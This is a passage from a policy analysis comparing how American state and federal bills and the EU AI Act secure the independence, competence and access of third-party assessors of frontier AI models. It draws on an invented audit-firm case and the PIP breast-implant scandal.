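| Who may do it | any competent third party | an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Who hires the assessor | the developer | the developer |
| How often | every year | continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Conflict rule | no financial interest in either direction, and no fee that depends on the results | left to regulations |
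| Publication | summary and redacted report within 30 days | the same |
| Developer's penalty | up to $1 million per violation per day | the same |

The compliance audit's bar on financial interests matches Illinois's almost word for word, so it has the same problem with research credits. The federal version is stronger in other respects. The auditor could question staff and examine systems as well as read documents. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that was a month late would face a penalty of up to $30 million.

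An IVO would have to judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, which no state law requires. The bill's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer forecasts benefits of $200 billion from a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes easily. It would still pass if a $50 million safeguard could have removed 90% of the risk, because the availability of a cheap improvement isn't part of the test. The developer is also likely to be the main source for the forecast of benefits, and it gains if that forecast is high.

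The conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs do not exist yet. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write them, and they would have to make IVOs report their sources of money and check the independence of their own staff and leaders. An applicant for a licence would have to show its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This requirement is broader than the Illinois rule because it would cover a rival's stake in the assessor. It would also be hard to meet, since every IVO's customers would be AI companies. The regulations would have to state how much of an IVO's income may come from the industry, and from any one developer.

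The ban on fees that depend on the results appears only in the part of the bill on compliance audits. The drafters probably expected the regulations to extend the ban to IVOs, but putting that in the statute would be safer.

The bill deals well with several other ways a developer can influence an assessment. The IVO must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a finished report it dislikes. The report must describe any material limits on what the IVO could see. If a redaction looks too broad, the Commerce Department can review it against the full text. The department can also order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which amounts to a back-check. The department should give that work to a different IVO, although the bill doesn't require this.

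An IVO would lose its licence if its plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work, if its methods became obsolete, or if a change compromised its independence. It would also lose it if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That exception gives IVOs a good reason to report bad news. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, leaving officials to work out which ones matter.

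Losing the licence would be almost the only serious penalty. Licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where a victim can show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. An IVO would therefore owe nothing for harm caused by carelessness, or for property damage even if it had been dishonest. A reasonable argument for this immunity is that few firms would accept a contract that exposed them to a trillion-dollar claim. But capping damages at several times the IVO's annual fees would have kept more of the incentive to be careful.

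The bill would also displace the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that states could not impose their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill on the last day of 2026, developers would have to hire compliance auditors by the end of 2027, about when the Illinois duty begins, so replacing that duty would delay audits little, if at all. But the duty to hire an IVO for assessments would probably begin no earlier than mid-2028, because it starts a year after the department licenses the first IVO able to take on the work.

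### Certification in Connecticut, and two other proposals

Connecticut is the only American state to have enacted an IVO scheme, which is voluntary for companies. According to AI Frontiers, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot, and a company with their certificate will have some help in court but not complete protection from liability.

As with Norwood's blight study, the legal benefit makes the certificate worth having even if nobody trusts it. Connecticut has limited this danger by keeping the benefit partial, and could limit it further by letting the injured person show the court how much of the IVO's income came from the defendant.

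California's SB 813 would have gone further by shielding developers from liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the Attorney General. It failed in 2026, though AI Frontiers expects similar bills to return. Virginia has asked a state commission to study independent verification organizations (IVOs).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a different kind of law, which has not been drafted as a bill. It would require frontier developers to undergo outside testing, place evaluators inside their companies and let the government block risky training. Its main advantage over a compliance audit is that it would require someone to test the model. Testing would need stricter independence rules than Illinois's, because a tester makes many more choices that can change the result than an auditor who compares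 a company's conduct with its framework.

### One auditor under every rule

An invented case shows how differently these rules treat the same relationship. A developer with $8 billion in annual revenue has spent $20 billion on AI over the past three years. It wants to hire an audit firm that earns $3 million a year and has three ties to it:

- The firm audited the developer last year, gets 40% of its income from these audits and hopes to be hired again.
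- The firm has $300,000 in unspent computing credits from the developer for its own research.
- The firm's lead auditor owns $20,000 worth of the developer's shares.

Local Law 144 doesn't cover safety audits, but its definition of independence is included for comparison.

| Rule | Repeat business | Research credits | Lead auditor's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | allowed | allowed | allowed |
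| Illinois SB 315 | allowed | unclear | allowed, if the report discloses them |
| Local Law 144's definition | probably allowed | unclear | probably barred |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | allowed | unclear | allowed, if the report discloses them |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | depends on the regulations | depends on the regulations | depends on the regulations, but probably barred |

Hiring the firm today would break no rule. California's ban on misleading statements might apply if the developer advertised the audit as independent without mentioning the ties. From 2028 Illinois would require the firm to disclose the lead auditor's shares, and a cautious developer would cancel the credits. Under the FRONTIER Act the firm could probably still do the compliance audit on the same terms. To work as an IVO, it would have to report its sources of income, and the Commerce Department might decide that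 40% from one developer was too much.

The firm can remove two of the ties in a day by returning the credits and putting someone without shares in charge. The repeat business is harder to give up and is the strongest incentive. If a harsh report cut the share price by 10%, the lead auditor would lose $2,000. If the firm lost next year's audit because of the report, it would lose $1.2 million. No American law now in force or due to take effect by 2028 limits that tie. Illinois could reduce it by adding either rotation or public selection of auditors to its Act.

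## Applying European law to AI safety assessments

Illinois bars financial interests between a developer and its auditor, but it does not license auditors. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does regulate who may assess some products. It requires a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates and supervises, to certify them before sale. Notified bodies do not assess the most capable general-purpose models, and the detailed rules on outside testing of those models are in a voluntary code.

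The rules depend on what a company sells. A high-risk AI system is a product with a sensitive use, such as software that helps diagnose cancer or ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model with systemic risk is one of the most capable models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group. The threshold in Illinois is ten times as high.

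### When a provider may assess its own system

Most providers of high-risk AI systems will do their own assessments. The assessment routes below come from the European Commission's online edition of *Article 43*, and the dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
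| Biometrics, such as recognising faces or emotions | the provider, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice | the provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other products with their own EU safety rules | whoever those rules require | 2 August 2028 |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can certify itself in Europe, but an employer in New York City needs an independent bias audit to use a similar tool. The Commission may extend outside assessment to these uses later, but it must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so a shortage of assessors could become a reason to keep self-assessment.

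The biometric rule depends on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards are late, and legislators gave this as a main reason for postponing the requirements. Until a complete standard exists, a provider needs a notified body. After that, a provider that applies the standard does not need one. This exemption makes sense if the standard is precise enough for an outsider to expose a false claim of compliance. If the standard is as loose as Norwood's code, the provider will decide for itself what the standard requires.

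The dates also leave a large gap for older products. A system that reaches the market before the requirements take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, as are later copies of the same design. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, August 2030, even if their design stays the same. A provider that expects an unfavorable assessment therefore has a good reason to start selling early.

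When biometric software needs assessment by a notified body, the provider may normally choose which one. If the software is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor assesses it instead.

The 2026 amendments added a separate route for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model or into a very large online platform. If the system needs outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it at once if the body performs badly. The provider pays the notified body directly but does not choose it, which is also the advantage of Franken's plan for rating agencies. Since most other high-risk uses need no notified body, the route will probably cover little beyond biometrics.

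### The duties of a notified body

The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of any other company with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors.

The Act also bars a notified body and its senior managers and assessors from taking a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They may not do anything else that might conflict with their independent judgment, particularly consultancy. Read literally, the ban on design work covers any provider's systems, not just those of the provider under assessment. A firm with a role like Goodfire's at OpenAI could hardly be a notified body for systems of that kind.

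A notified body needs enough permanent technical, legal and scientific staff, and enough in-house expertise to judge a subcontractor's work. Under the 2026 amendments, its application must also specify which types of AI it wants to assess, so approval for systems that process text would not cover AI agents.

The assessor must have "appropriate" liability insurance unless its member state takes on the liability. Insurance helps victims collect damages, but it also reduces the assessor's own loss if caught making a false report (L in the earlier model). To restore the incentive to report honestly, the insurer would have to charge careless assessors more or refuse to cover deliberate falsehoods.

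EU medical-device law forbids notified bodies to link the pay of managers and assessors to the results of assessments, but Article 31 of the AI Act, surprisingly, does not. The article's general duty to safeguard impartiality probably rules out a bonus for each certificate issued, though an explicit ban would have been safer. The article also sets no limit on how much of its income a notified body may earn from one provider or how long it may keep the same client.

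Notified bodies that already certify products such as medical devices can assess the AI in them for now, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### The PIP breast implants

Europe has relied on notified bodies for decades, and one of their worst failures involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. PIP had approval for a medical-grade silicone gel but filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. It had chosen and paid a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, to check its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited eight times, always by appointment, and never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP hid the evidence before the visits. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time roughly 300,000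 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and there is no sign that it knew about the gel. Being paid by PIP may still have influenced its inspections. PIP could have switched to any of dozens of other notified bodies, and a body that made unannounced visits and cut open implants would have been less attractive to a manufacturer. This explanation is plausible but unproven.

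A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. This duty was weak because notified bodies rarely find such evidence without making checks.

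The Court left national law to determine whether a careless notified body owed patients damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, but in 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, it accepted that notified bodies can be liable for harm to patients. French courts disagreed with one another for years, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

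In April 2017 the EU adopted a stricter Medical Device Regulation, which requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. A lead auditor must generally stop auditing a manufacturer after three years. Manufacturers must also disclose whether another notified body has refused their application, which makes it harder to look for a lenient one. National authorities and the Commission jointly examine notified bodies before designation.

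If an unannounced visit had a 60% chance of exposing a fraud like PIP's (an invented figure), two visits in ten years would have an 84% chance of exposing it. But the stricter rules led to a shortage of notified bodies, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates.

Koivula and Tlaie offer the TÜV organisations as a model for AI. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded the first of these organisations to inspect and insure boilers. Insuring the boilers gave it a reason to prevent explosions. TÜV Rheinland did not insure PIP's implants, so the history supports linking inspection to insurance more than it supports using the TÜV organisations as a model.

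The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits but has no rule on unannounced visits like the one for medical devices. An assessor of AI could cheaply do something similar by opening an ordinary customer account and repeating some tests on the public product. This would reveal whether the provider had supplied a specially prepared version for testing, as Meta did with Llama 4.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

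The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but it does not require an outsider to take part. That requirement comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to assess at least four risks before release: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. With two exceptions, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test the model for each risk, in addition to the developer's own staff.

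One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur, and the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if no outsider has tested it, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

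This exception is reasonable for a cheaper version of an existing model, but it should rarely cover a flagship, which usually has to be more capable to be worth releasing. Developers probably can't use it to increase capability in small steps either, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and an exempt model has skipped part of it. Its weakness is that the developer runs the benchmarks that determine whether it needs an outside assessor. The short assessments under American environmental law had a similar flaw.

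The other exception applies when a developer looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but fails to appoint one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk, and explain to the Commission's AI Office how it met the conditions.

This exception is too wide, because the developer sets the terms that evaluators may refuse. Suppose five qualified evaluators each have an independent 30% chance of accepting a reasonable offer. The developer's search will fail 17% of the time. If a low fee or a ban on publishing lowers each evaluator's chance of accepting to 10%, the search will fail 59% of the time. The AI Office should ask to see the offer and the evaluators' reasons for declining. Better still, it could find an evaluator itself.

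The Code's definition of independence makes the problem worse. An evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" and must reach its conclusions free from the Signatory's control. Many specialist assessors would struggle to meet this standard, as they would with a strict cap on income from one client. A developer that applies the definition more strictly can more easily claim that it could find no qualified evaluator.

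A qualified evaluator also needs significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, good information security, and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. No authority licenses evaluators, so the developer judges whether they qualify and explains its choice to the AI Office. The Code's first draft gave officials a larger role by naming the AI Office as a possible tester before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*.

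### Access, time and publication

The Code's rules on access are more specific than those in the American laws. Where appropriate, evaluators should have access to the model's internal workings, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough computing power and engineering help. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, which is longer than any continuous access OpenAI had given an outside tester before a release, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 ratings.

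A four-week delay can be expensive for a developer. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, the delay would cost $140 million. But outside evaluators can work alongside the developer's own testers, and if that cut the delay to five days, the cost would fall to $25 million. The objection about cost is strongest when a developer invites evaluators only after finishing its own tests, and the developer can avoid this by inviting them earlier.

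Security is a better objection to giving evaluators access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to see inside a model to find hidden risks, but also examine how remote access could expose it to theft or leaks. The Code lets developers take security measures, including background checks. Those measures should determine where and on which computer an evaluator works, but they would rarely justify refusing everyone access.

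The developer's report to the AI Office must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks and may be redacted only where national security law requires it, whereas officials in Illinois receive a redacted audit report. But the Code requires the developer to attach an outside evaluator's own report only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. A contract with strict confidentiality terms could therefore keep the evaluator's report from the AI Office, though not the results. The public receives only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

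The Code gives evaluators stronger rights after release. Developers must give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections would be at least as useful before release, when a finding could still change the release decision, but the Code does not extend them to that stage, so evaluators have to negotiate them by contract.

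### Who has signed

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. According to TechInformed, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach". It was evidently willing to accept outside testing. Meta declined to sign any of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation, according to Euronews (2025). The list includes no major Chinese developer, although the best models with public weights now come from China.

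The Act still binds companies that have not signed the Code, and they must show compliance another way. They avoid the Code's explicit duty to look for outside evaluators, but officials may ask them more questions. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The 2026 amendments confirm that signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

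### What the Commission can do itself

The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without relying on an evaluator chosen by the developer. Under the Commission's *Article 92*, it can do so to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. Detailed rules on access and on selecting the experts took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026).

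Some of these experts may come from a 60-member scientific panel, whose appointment the Commission announced in June (Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026)). Members cannot work for a developer or have a contract with one during their renewable two-year term, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. That rule would not stop a member from joining a developer the day after leaving the panel. A one-year cooling-off period would help, at least for members who had evaluated that developer's models.

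The EU's power to have experts evaluate a model is its best protection against a developer's influence, because the developer neither selects the experts nor needs to agree to the evaluation. But the EU does not use this power routinely, so most models may never undergo such an evaluation. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with much higher pay for technical staff. The 2026 amendments include a promise of "adequate resources" for the office but no number.

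The amendments also let the AI Office recover its costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules, but not from companies that comply. This gives the office a financial interest in finding violations, though a small one, because fines go to the EU's general budget.

### Approving assessors or banning financial interests

A rule that only bans financial interests is cheap to administer and can cover an assessor's shares, but it doesn't address the assessor's competence. The two European systems cover more, but only one involves approval by an authority.

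| | Bare ban on financial interests | Notified body | Evaluator under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the assessor | nobody | a national authority | nobody, but the developer must explain its choice |
| A rival's stake in the assessor | allowed | barred | not covered |
| Consulting for the developer | unclear | barred if it might affect independence | barred if it creates dependence |
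| Repeat business | allowed | no limit stated | barred if it creates dependence |
| Competence | not covered | the authority checks it | the developer judges it |
| Liability insurance | not required | required | not required |

The hypothetical audit firm in the American comparison got 40% of its income from one developer, held unspent credits, and had a lead auditor with shares in the developer. Under the Code, the 40% would probably count as financial dependence, while credits worth a tenth of the firm's income might not. How the Code treated the shares would depend on the firm's conflict-of-interest policy. An authority supervising notified bodies would probably object to the shares and perhaps the credits, but it would have no explicit rule against the repeat business. The Code is stricter than the rules for notified bodies on repeat business, the strongest of the three incentives, although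 the developer applies the Code's test first.

Official approval and a ban on financial interests would not have been enough to stop PIP, because TÜV Rheinland was already a designated notified body and no stake in the manufacturer came to light. Unannounced visits and tests of implants bought from ordinary suppliers would have had a much better chance. The AI Act has adopted the designation system but does not require equivalent checks, so the authorities that supervise notified bodies should ask for them before the biometric rules take effect in December 2027.
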